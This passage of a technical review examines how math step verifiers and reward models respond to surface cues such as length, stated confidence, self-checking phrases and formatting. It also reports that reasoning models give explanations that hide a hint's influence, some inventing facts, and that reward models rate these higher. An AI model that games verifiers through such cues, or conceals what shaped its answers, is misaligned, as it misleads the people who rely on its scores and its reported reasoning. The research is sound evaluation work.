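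On ProcessBench, the jointly trained verifier averaged an F1 of 60.9 for locating the first error. Another verifier trained on PRM800K from the same base model scored 56.5. The paper gives no ProcessBench result for its own verifier before the correction, so the effect of the length terms is uncertain. Its comparison also omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which averages about 73 in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments.

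Zheng and colleagues also applied the correction to VersaPRM, a multi-subject verifier, where it again improved accuracy and shortened solutions on questions from fields such as economics, biology and philosophy. In a reinforcement learning run, a policy rewarded by a corrected verifier wrote shorter and more accurate solutions than one rewarded by the original.

### Why the two studies disagree

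Several differences between the studies could explain why Zheng and colleagues found a rise and Tiwari and colleagues a slight fall.

Different verifiers and labels could plausibly explain why the two studies' plots differ. Zheng and colleagues trained their main verifier on PRM800K, where longer steps may be correct more often, while Tiwari and colleagues' two verifiers were trained on other data. However, both studies also used verifiers from the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM family. Without a correction, Zheng and colleagues' version selected MATH500 solutions with an average length of 595.2, the highest among their four verifiers. With the correction, the average fell to 330.6.

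That drop does not prove that the Qwen verifier prefers longer text. The paper's tables do not give the average length of all 16 candidates, so 595.2 has no baseline. A verifier can also select padded solutions often without giving them higher scores on average, because best-of-N selection favors the largest upward shifts in score.

Tiwari and colleagues' figures show how strong this effect could be. For Qwen, lengthening changed scores by −0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the changes are independent and normally distributed, each padded version has a 31% chance of outscoring its original. If eight originals have the same score, the chance that at least one padded version beats them all is 95%. The figures for Skywork give the same percentages. Real solutions rarely tie, and if one original is far ahead of the others, the chance that the verifier selects a padded solution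 drops to 31%. But a verifier could still often select padded text even though padding slightly lowers scores on average.

A high starting score can hide a verifier's preference for length. If padding adds 0.5 to the difference between the "correct" and "incorrect" logits, a score of 0.50 rises to 0.62, but a score of 0.98 rises only to 0.988. The same logit change raises the first score about fifteen times as much as the second. Many of Tiwari and colleagues' solutions probably had starting scores near 1, which could explain why they found no noticeable rise. It cannot explain the small falls, because a limit at 1 can shrink an increase but cannot reverse it.

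Zheng and colleagues' plots show the scores of individual steps. Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest-scoring or last step, which can miss a rise in the other steps' scores.

A longer version may deserve a higher score if it makes an inference explicit. DeepSeek's rewrite of the polar-coordinates solution, for example, describes how the point's position on the axis relates to its angle. GPT-4o's edits may have added less explanation of this kind. The amount of text does not seem to be the main difference, because GPT-4o more than doubled the word count in Tiwari and colleagues' published example, while Zheng and colleagues asked for only a slight expansion.

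Repeated text is a better test of whether length affects scores because it adds no information. But *PRMBench* counts redundant steps as errors, so by that standard a verifier would be wrong to give the same score after repetition.

Zheng and colleagues plotted the bias toward longer steps for only one verifier, and their selection results do not establish it in the others, so their evidence does not support calling the bias pervasive, as they do. Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion about length bias covers only the two verifiers they tested, so a different verifier could score longer steps higher without contradicting it.

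### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would run both sets of edited solutions through the same three verifiers: Zheng and colleagues' PRM800K verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. It would record the change in each step's logit difference and in the whole solution's score. It would also report results separately for correct and incorrect steps, since a preference for length does the most damage when it raises the scores of incorrect steps.

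Each step would also need several versions: a reworded version of the same length, an exact repetition, a version padded with empty phrases, and a version with a useful explanation. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Different verifiers or labels | The same edits raise scores with some verifiers and not with others |
| Scores near the limit | Logit differences rise clearly, but scores near 1 hardly move |
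| Combining rule | Step scores rise, but the lowest or last score often does not |
| Useful detail | Explanations raise scores, but repetition and empty phrases do not |
| Reaction to rewording | Rewording at the same length changes scores as much as padding |

A final comparison would run best-of-N selection twice for each verifier, once with ordinary solutions and once with the same solutions plus their padded versions. If average scores barely changed but accuracy fell in the second test, uneven shifts in individual scores would be enough to explain the drop. If a correction also improved accuracy in the first test, it would be useful for solutions that no one had deliberately lengthened.

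## Confident wording and phrases of self-checking

A solution's tone can affect its score even when length is not a factor. "The answer is 12" and "I'm not sure, but I think the answer is 12" give the same answer, so a verifier that judges only correctness should score them the same. Researchers have studied three such cues: words of certainty or doubt, phrases that imitate self-checking ("wait, let me think"), and explanations that leave out what the answer was based on. Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose judges and preference reward models, and little of it concerns mathematical solutions.

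### Certainty and doubt in answers with a reference

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the test closest to answer checking. One part of this benchmark contains 2,000 responses to factual questions, each with a reference answer and a human verdict on its correctness. GPT-4o rewrote each response once with an expression of certainty, such as "I am confident that", and once with an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure". The researchers sampled these expressions by frequency from the 20 most common of each kind in language models' writing. Human annotators corrected any unnatural wording in the rewritten responses.

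Five language models judged all three versions. The table shows the percentage they accepted of 844 correct and 156 incorrect responses written by GPT-4. The figures for incorrect responses follow from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, certain | Correct, doubtful | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, certain | Incorrect, doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 38.4 | 12.8 |
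| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 16.7 | 11.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 26.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 |

Expressions of doubt made four of the five judges less likely to accept a response, whether or not it was correct. Across all 1,000 responses, they cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 87.5% to 53.9% and GPT-4o's from 91.0% to 76.0%. The effect was smaller on responses from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, where GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers fell from 88.9% to 82.3%.

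Expressions of certainty left the judges' acceptance roughly unchanged or lowered it, so a writer would gain by leaving out doubt but not by adding words like "certainly".

The paper concludes that larger judges are more robust, but GPT-4o is an exception. Expressions of doubt changed its verdict on 19.8% of the correct GPT-4 responses, compared with 8.8% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo.

Some of the expressions could be mistaken for a refusal to answer. One response begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives an answer. The expressions made little difference to human judges' accuracy. Three people graded 100 plain responses, three others graded the versions expressing certainty, and three more graded the versions expressing doubt. The groups' accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0% respectively, a difference of about one judgement in 300. The test is too small to rule out a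 slight effect, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would have shown.

EMBER also tests whether judges can pick the correct response from a pair without a reference answer. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time with plain responses, 88.3% when only the correct response expressed doubt, and 96.2% when only the incorrect one did. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 77.0%, 46.8% and 94.1%. Changing the judges' prompts reduced this effect but did not remove it.

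### Stated confidence in reward models

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence scores instead of phrases. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response in pairs from RewardBench, where one response is marked as better. A prompt explained the 0-to-10 scale. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3.

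When two copies of a response differed only in this number, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high number, even if the response was the worse one in its original pair. They also chose the worse response much more often when it had a high number and the better one had a low number.

These results are compatible with EMBER's finding that certainty does not help. Leng and colleagues compared high confidence with low confidence, but not with the same response without a number. A penalty for low numbers could therefore explain the whole preference for high ones.

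Fein and colleagues ran a similar test on five reward models, putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an otherwise unchanged answer. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt. Adding doubt to the correct answer lowered their accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect one by 22.6% on average. Several of these models penalise length, but the doubtful version is only seven words longer, which is unlikely to account for such a large drop.

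Human ratings may be one source of this preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that raters in preference datasets mark down expressions of uncertainty and are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. EMBER's human judges showed no comparable bias, perhaps because they had a reference answer. The PRM800K labellers had no reference solution, so assertive wording may have misled them more easily.

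### When doubt is evidence of an error

Penalising doubt is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that 70% of a writer's answers are correct, and that the writer expresses doubt in 10% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones. The chance that an answer is correct is then:

with doubt: 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.12) = 0.37

without doubt: 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18) = 0.78

A verifier that cannot check an answer should give a lower score to responses that express doubt. If it has a reliable reference answer, doubt adds no information, because a response that matches the reference is correct however hesitant it sounds. EMBER's judges had the reference answer in the question-answering test, so they were wrong to penalize doubt. A step verifier has no reference and can check some steps better than others, so doubt could be useful evidence when the mathematics in a step is hard to check.

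How useful self-checking phrases are as a cue depends on the model that wrote them. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) found that models trained to state their confidence wrote longer answers and checked their work more when confidence was low, so self-checking is a sign of uncertainty in those models. But *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that language models often do not know when they are wrong. Rewording only the least confident responses to sound uncertain helped raters spot errors no more than rewording every response did.

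A test for reliance on tone has to hold correctness fixed, for example by adding the same expression of doubt to correct and incorrect answers. If the scores fall, the verifier is relying on the wording. This reliance might still improve its accuracy on writers who express more doubt when they are wrong.

The right result also depends on what the model is for. Fein and colleagues propose this order for a reward model that is capable of the task:

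correct ≥ correct with doubt ≥ incorrect with doubt ≥ incorrect

This order rewards a writer for being honest about a wrong answer. A verifier that scores only correctness should instead give both correct versions the same score and both incorrect versions the same, lower score.

Leng and colleagues' correction also aims for honest confidence. They fine-tune the reward model with this loss:

−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

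The first term of the loss teaches the model to prefer high confidence on the better response, and the second teaches it to prefer low confidence on the worse one. After training, the model favoured low confidence on the worse responses. The loss still lets confidence affect the score, so it would not stop tone from affecting a verifier's scores.

Removing the influence of stated confidence entirely can discard useful information. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models preferred the label "confidence: high" on questions where they ranked the right answer first, and lower labels where they did not. They then removed the part of each model's internal representation associated with stated confidence. The correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

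Developers can also build a penalty for doubt into a checker's instructions. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) includes a prompt for checking solutions against a standard answer, and the prompt requires the solutions to contain no doubt or speculative reasoning. Its list of phrases to avoid includes "let us assume", a standard way to begin a proof by contradiction. A checker that followed this instruction literally would reject some valid proofs.

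### Phrases that imitate self-checking

*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the appearance of reflection can change a verdict. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, tended to prefer the second of two responses. On one human-preference dataset, it chose the better response 60% of the time when that response came first and 85% when it came second. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model treated the earlier response as reasoning and the later one as the conclusion.

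To test this, they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses. They report that the phrase shifted verdicts further towards the second response, an effect they call superficial reflection bias. They present the results only in a chart, which covers DeepSeek models.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to training that favours text resembling reasoning. However, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a dedicated reasoning model, showed a similar pattern. Its original preference for the second response was stronger than R1's. It was 39% accurate when the better response came first and 93% accurate when it came second. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two models share some training data.

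The phrase's position also makes the result hard to apply to verifiers. When "wait" appears between two answers, it can read as if one writer is withdrawing the first answer and replacing it with the second, which would be a reason to choose the second. A verifier usually sees a single solution, with any such phrase inside it. The test also didn't compare the phrase with a neutral sentence in the same position. In a separate experiment, adding irrelevant sentences to a response changed R1's accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the same preference set, so some of the effect may come from the interruption rather than the wording.

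Wang and colleagues tried three remedies for other biases: a prompt that warns about specific biases, worked examples of unbiased judging, and a general instruction to reflect on possible bias. They did not test any of them on the self-checking phrase. The closest evidence is on judges' preference for the second response, which the remedies did little to reduce. Without a remedy, accuracy averaged over five judges on one preference set was 4 points higher when the better response came second. The gap was 6 points with the warning, 9 with the instruction to reflect, and 4 with the examples. The paper's headline improvement of up to 27% is for a different bias, in which judges follow a false claim about what most people chose.

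Reasoning before giving a verdict may make a judge less sensitive to some superficial cues. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that it made verdicts more consistent across six kinds of bias, including those related to length and irrelevant text, but the six did not include phrases that imitate self-checking.

### Explanations that leave out a hint

A solution can also look better because it hides a weakness. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours answer B. When a hint changed a reasoning model's answer, they sampled more responses to the same question. Some responses described the hint's influence, while others gave the same answer without mentioning it.

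GPT-4o, used as a reward model, rated each response separately from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the user's instructions. Excluding ties, it rated the response that did not admit the hint's influence higher in 63% of pairs from a Gemini model and 71% of pairs from a Qwen model. Some hints came with an instruction not to be influenced by them, so admitting the influence meant admitting disobedience. But GPT-4o also strongly preferred responses that did not admit the influence when the hints came without that instruction.

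The responses in each pair reached the same final answer through different reasoning. In one example, the response that acknowledges the hint first identifies the right answer, then abandons it in deference to the professor. The other response invents a fact to support the professor's choice. Both are seriously flawed, and a good verifier should reject them. GPT-4o may have penalised the visible change of mind, the deference to authority or the hesitant tone, but the experiment cannot separate these effects.

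Length is another possible explanation. Chua and Evans found that the shorter response in a pair hid the hint 69% of the time for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen. A judge that always chose the shorter response would show the same kind of preference. To isolate tone, an experiment would need to change only how hesitantly a response states its inferences, while keeping the inferences and length the same.

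### Evidence from step verifiers and mathematics

Few studies have tested these cues on reasoning verifiers. In the most direct test of step verifiers, Shihab and colleagues added phrases such as "Clearly" to each step and found only a small effect. They did not test expressions of doubt, which had the larger effect on EMBER's judges.

*PRMBench* includes a category of confidently stated errors, which GPT-4o created by altering correct solutions. The 14 open step verifiers averaged 64.2 on these errors and 61.5 on ordinary false statements, and 11 of the 14 scored higher on the confident ones. Confident errors were therefore no harder to detect overall. But the two categories contain different errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Solutions with confident errors had fewer wrong steps on average (1.7 compared with 2.8), and the first one came later (step 11.4 compared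 with step 8.0).

EMBER's question-answering test provides direct evidence about answer checkers, but its questions are factual and its judges date from 2024 or earlier. Gupta and Joshi do not mention tone in their account of the patterns that fool answer checkers.

In a related experiment on mathematics questions, Wang and colleagues added statements that credited a wrong option to an expert, then asked models to choose among ten answers. Accuracy fell from 60% to 33% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 53% to 43% for GPT-4o, but only from 94% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1. R1 was also by far the most accurate without the false statements, which suggests that a model is harder to mislead when it can solve the problem itself.

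## Formatting cues and errors on unfamiliar kinds of solution

A trained verifier gives a superficial cue the same weight in every text, even when a different writer uses the cue in a way unrelated to correctness. Testing the verifier on solutions like those in its training data will not reveal the problem, because in those solutions the cue still accompanies correct work.

Take an invented cue, an equation set on its own line, which appears in 60% of the correct steps in the training data and 20% of the incorrect ones. A verifier that has learned this multiplies the odds that a step is correct by 3 when the layout is present (0.6/0.2) and by 0.5 when it is absent (0.4/0.8). Suppose its other evidence puts a correct step at 0.80 and an incorrect one at 0.50. The final scores then depend on which steps have the layout:

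| Steps with the layout | Score of the correct step | Score of the incorrect step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct one | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Only the incorrect one | 0.67 | 0.75 |

In the training data, the layout appears only in the correct step in 48% of such pairs and only in the incorrect step in 8%, so the cue usually helps. It can change which step the verifier picks only if it differs between the candidates. If a new writer always or never uses the layout, both scores shift but their order stays the same, so the verifier still picks the right step, although a verifier with a fixed cut-off may make more mistakes.

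Two studies of guided search report that step verifiers do worse on unfamiliar material. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), a verifier's scores correlated better with correctness on GSM8K and MATH, which supplied its training problems, than on other problem sets. The other sets may be harder, so unfamiliarity is not the only possible cause. The scores also became less reliable deeper into a solution.

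*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) tested Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on solutions written by two different language models. It measured the verifiers' uncertainty by scoring the same text repeatedly with random parts of the verifier switched off. On unfamiliar steps, scores varied widely and accuracy fell sharply. In one example, an incorrect unfamiliar step scored 0.85 and a correct familiar one scored 0.76.

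### Step verifiers applied to reasoning models

Reasoning models write long, exploratory text that is very unlike the solutions in most verifiers' training data. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the verifier Qwen2.5-Math-PRM could guide these models. At each step, the reasoning model produced five candidate continuations, each ending at a blank line. The verifier scored them, and the system added the highest-scoring one to the solution.

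The table shows accuracy in percent, first for a single unguided attempt and then with the verifier's guidance. The last three models are reasoning models.

| Model writing the solution | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
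| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |

Guidance improved all twelve results for the standard mathematical models, sometimes by more than 70% of the original accuracy. According to Dontsov and colleagues, reasoning models gained nothing and lost up to 14%. Their table has one large exception, which the text does not mention. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 24% to 41.5% on OlympiadBench, the largest percentage-point gain of any model. This could be a misprint, since the model solved only 32% of those problems even with four unguided attempts at each. If the figure is right, the claim that guidance never helps reasoning models is wrong.

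The other eight results for reasoning models all fell, but several fell only slightly. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved about six fewer of the 500 problems in MATH500. The evidence that guidance usually failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made results worse.

Some reasoning models also had little room to improve. Given four unguided attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 75% of the MATH500 problems at least once, barely more than the 74% it solved in one attempt. Mathstral-7B had more room for a good verifier to help, since it solved 40% in one attempt and 58% at least once in four. Limited room cannot explain every failure, however, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 65% at least once in four attempts, yet guidance lowered its accuracy from 54% to 49.4%.

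DeepSeekMath-7B was also trained with reinforcement learning, but without a separate thinking phase, and it benefited from guidance. Dontsov and colleagues therefore suspect the thinking phase is the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

#### Problems with choosing step by step

The selection procedure may work poorly on exploratory text, whatever cues the verifier relies on. A blank line usually marks the end of a complete inference in a conventional solution, but in a reasoning model's text it may follow a remark such as "Let me think again". The verifier may then have to compare a remark with a calculation.

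Many exploratory steps are correct but unnecessary. In one published example, Qwen3-8B finds that 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100 equals −50, then checks its method on the first two, four, six and ten terms. If five candidate continuations are all valid checks like these, the verifier cannot choose among them by correctness, and small differences in wording or layout can decide which one it picks.

Errors also matter less in exploratory text, because the model can retract them later. A wrong first attempt may be more useful than a safe restatement if it leads to the right method. Always choosing the step that looks most correct could therefore discourage useful exploration, even if the verifier judged correctness perfectly. To separate these problems from reliance on formatting, researchers could have the verifier choose among complete solutions by reasoning models, or divide the text into larger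 units.

#### Thinking traces and final responses

In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a larger version of the verifier, to score the exploratory traces and tidy final responses that DeepSeek-R1 and a Gemini model wrote for 1,000 problems. The two models' scores overlapped heavily for traces but separated more clearly for final responses.

A verifier that can tell two writers apart may still be unable to tell good reasoning from bad, so Zou and colleagues added a practical test. They had verifiers choose the best 1,000 of 59,000 Gemini traces, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the chosen traces. The table shows the fine-tuned model's accuracy on MATH500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

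| How the training examples were chosen | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.4% | 34.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, from traces | 67.8% | 33.3% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, from traces | 71.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from traces | 73.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from traces | 77.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, from final responses | 77.8% | 40.9% |
| By people | 78.8% | 41.4% |

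Scoring the final responses worked slightly better than scoring the traces, which suggests that the exploratory text was harder to judge. But all of the four verifiers except Math-Shepherd also chose better traces than random selection did, so their scores on unfamiliar text were still informative.

Zou and colleagues attribute the difficulty partly to a mismatch in structure and formatting. They also note that traces branch, revise earlier assumptions and move less smoothly from one step to the next. Their comparison changes all of these features at once, so it doesn't show how much formatting contributes.

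### Predicting the score from early layers

Dontsov and colleagues looked for the cause inside Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The verifier processes text through 28 layers, each representing every token as a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple regression that predicts a quantity from one layer's activations. If a probe on an early layer can predict the verifier's final score, information closely related to that score is available before most of the processing is done.

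They collected 12,000 steps from each model, trained the probes on five-sixths of them and tested them on the rest. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score.

For standard mathematical models, R² started near zero and peaked only in the second half of the layers. For reasoning models, it exceeded 0.6 from the second layer and kept rising in later ones. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the verifier processes reasoning models' text through shallow pattern matching.

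That conclusion is plausible, but a mixture of kinds of step could produce the same result. Suppose half of a reasoning model's steps are brief remarks, which the verifier scores at 0.9 on average, and half are calculations, which it scores at 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each group. A probe that could only tell remarks from calculations would reach an R² of 0.64, even if the verifier scored each calculation according to its logic.

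The probes' predictions also keep improving in later layers, so the second layer does not fully determine the score. A more informative test would run the probes on calculations alone, matched for length and position. If the second layer still predicted their scores well, the case for shallow processing would be much stronger.

### Internal features that respond to formatting

A probe does not identify which properties of the text it uses. For this, Dontsov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable pattern, such as a fraction or a closing bracket. The standard training loss is

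‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|yᵢ|

Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ is its reconstruction, and yᵢ is the strength of feature i. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Dontsov and colleagues trained a variant that keeps about 60 of 32,768 features active at a time, using 800 million tokens written by a standard Qwen mathematics model and DeepSeek-R1.

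They then looked for features in layer 15 that were more active on reasoning models' text, using the score

preference = a(reasoning) / (a(reasoning) + a(standard))

where a is a feature's average activation per token. They required a preference above 0.7, which means that the feature was at least 2.3 times as active on reasoning models' text. To check that the preference was consistent, they compared 108 pairs of text collections and reserved 36 of them for validation.

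Of the 50 features that passed, ten responded to mathematical content or to the way people discuss it. One responded to terms such as "remainder", "slope" and "perimeter". The other 40 responded to whitespace, special characters, punctuation and similar details. Dontsov and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the verifier relies on style rather than mathematical content.

That conclusion is too strong because of how the features were selected. Both groups of models solved problems from the same sets, so their mathematics should be broadly similar while their style differs. Features chosen to distinguish the groups would therefore mostly concern style, even in a verifier that scored only the mathematics. A verifier also has to represent spaces and brackets to read an equation.

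Dontsov and colleagues also did not measure whether the 40 features affect the score. They did not switch any of them off or report how strongly each one correlates with the score. The 80% figure lacks a baseline because they did not classify features that favour standard solutions. If most of those also respond to formatting, the result is weak evidence about reasoning models in particular.

Even if these features affect the score, they may not explain the failed guidance. The verifier always chose among five continuations by the same model. If all five share the unusual formatting, their scores may rise or fall together without changing which one ranks highest. Formatting could still interfere by pushing every score close to 0 or 1, or by varying between the continuations, but the feature analysis tested neither possibility.

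#### Why autoencoders may favour simple cues

Sparse autoencoders may also find simple cues more easily than reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features of general-purpose language models that earlier researchers would have selected as signs of reasoning. They took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into web text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the set-up.

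Researchers tested 248 of the remaining features by having Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples. Some counterexamples contained no reasoning but still activated a feature, and others paraphrased real reasoning but no longer activated the feature. None of the 248 met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. In their simplified model, reasoning text produces one constant signal, such as the word "wait", plus a part of size b that varies across k − 1 other directions as the phrasing and structure change. With a sparsity penalty λ, the expected share of the varying part that the autoencoder keeps is at most

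√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The limit is 48% at u = 1. With four times as many directions, u doubles to 2 and the limit falls to 5%. The constant signal is much easier to keep, so an autoencoder can discard most of what distinguishes one piece of reasoning from another while preserving the cue that accompanies the reasoning.

If the same happens in step verifiers, formatting features could dominate the results even when the verifier also follows the mathematics. Ma and colleagues did not test verifiers, and they note that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. Their results weaken the inference from the 50 features but do not show that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM reasons well.

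A direct test would switch off the 40 formatting features and repeat the selection experiment, then do the same with 40 random features of similar strength as a control. Rewriting the candidates in a uniform layout would test the same idea without access to the verifier's internals. If either change restored the benefit of guidance for reasoning models, formatting would be a convincing explanation.

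### Correcting scores by changing internal features

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, did change features inside step verifiers. They wanted to reduce the scores of incorrect steps that a verifier rates highly, and they blame these errors on features such as style, length and common expressions. Their causal diagram has three arrows:

feature → reasoning

feature → score

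reasoning → score

The feature affects both how a solution is written and how annotators label it, so the text correlates with the score independently of the solution's logic.

To find such features, they trained a sparse autoencoder on every layer of Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, using 18,000 solutions. They labelled steps by hand, separating incorrect steps with high scores from all other steps. They then used a t-test to identify features whose average activation differed clearly between the two groups.

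The correction asks what score a step would receive at each possible strength of the feature. For each strength z, the method sets the feature to z, reconstructs the activations and records the resulting score. It then averages these scores according to how common each strength is:

adjusted score = Σ score(step, feature set to z) × P(z)

Suppose that a feature is off in 70% of steps and on in the other 30%, and that two invented steps have these scores:

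| Step | Original score | Feature off | Feature on | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, with the feature | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Correct, without the feature | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The adjustment reverses the original ranking, so the correct step now scores higher than the incorrect one. It gives every step the same mixture of feature strengths, so a step no longer benefits from having the feature.

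Song and colleagues call this backdoor adjustment, after a standard formula in causal inference. The formula normally estimates a feature's effect from observed cases in which the feature varies. Here the feature is part of the text, so each step has only one value of it. The edited activations supply the missing cases, so the accuracy of the result depends on the quality of the edits.

#### Gains in guided search

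The method was tested in beam search, keeping four partial solutions at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the correction.

| Model writing the solution | Verifier | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Math-Shepherd | 40.1 → 43.7 | 55.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 46.6 → 48.6 | 60.9 → 62.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Math-Shepherd | 48.3 → 51.7 | 78.1 → 80.7 |
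| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9 → 56.4 | 80.1 → 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | 77.0 → 80.3 | 96.8 → 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 78.1 → 80.6 | 96.5 → 97.0 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K. The method requires the autoencoders and extra scoring for every step, but no retraining of the verifier.

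A control experiment supports the choice of features. Changing the selected features lowered the scores of highly rated incorrect steps by about 0.04 on average and barely affected other steps. Changing random features had almost no effect on either group. Both experiments reconstructed the activations in the same way, so reconstruction errors are unlikely to explain the difference. Song and colleagues report this control only for scores, not for search accuracy.

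These results show that changing internal features can improve a verifier's choices, but they do not establish that those features represent formatting or any other superficial cue. Song and colleagues do not say what most of the selected features respond to. A feature could have passed the t-test because it responds to a topic, such as geometry, in which the verifier often misses errors. Their autoencoder is also much less sparse than Dontsov and colleagues', with an average of about 3,600 active features in one layer of Math-Shepherd, so its individual features may be harder to interpret.

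Two of the paper's examples cast doubt on the hand labels. According to the commentary on a hyperbola problem, the solution wrongly claims that two asymptotes are perpendicular. The printed solution makes no such claim and correctly derives a distance of 2√5 between the foci. The commentary on another problem describes a sign error that changes the answer from −256 to 256, but the printed solution ends with −256. If the labelled data contain similar mistakes, some of the selected features may have little to do with the errors they are supposed to explain.

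The experiments also do not test Dontsov and colleagues' explanation, because all three models that wrote the solutions were standard models rather than reasoning models. Applying the correction to reasoning models would show whether it helps where guidance failed.

### From mathematics to code

Verifiers seem to have less trouble with a change of subject than with a change from tidy solutions to exploratory ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, AAAI 2026) trained two step verifiers from Qwen2.5-72B, one on mathematics and one on programming, and used each to select solutions to programming problems. The percentages below are averages of their results on four benchmarks.

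| Model writing the code | No selection | Majority vote | Mathematics verifier | Code verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics verifier did better than the code verifier in eight of the twelve comparisons, equally well in two and worse in two. The quality of the training labels may have differed, because a language model wrote and labelled the programming solutions, while the mathematical data included human labels and went through additional filtering. The results therefore do not show that mathematics is better training for judging code.

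Both verifiers raised the average score of QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, although they slightly lowered its score on one benchmark, BigCodeBench. Step verifiers can therefore be useful with at least some reasoning models. The contrast with Dontsov and colleagues' results has several possible causes. Chen and colleagues mainly evaluated their verifiers with best-of-N selection, which avoids choosing among fragments after every blank line, and their verifiers had far more than 7 billion parameters.

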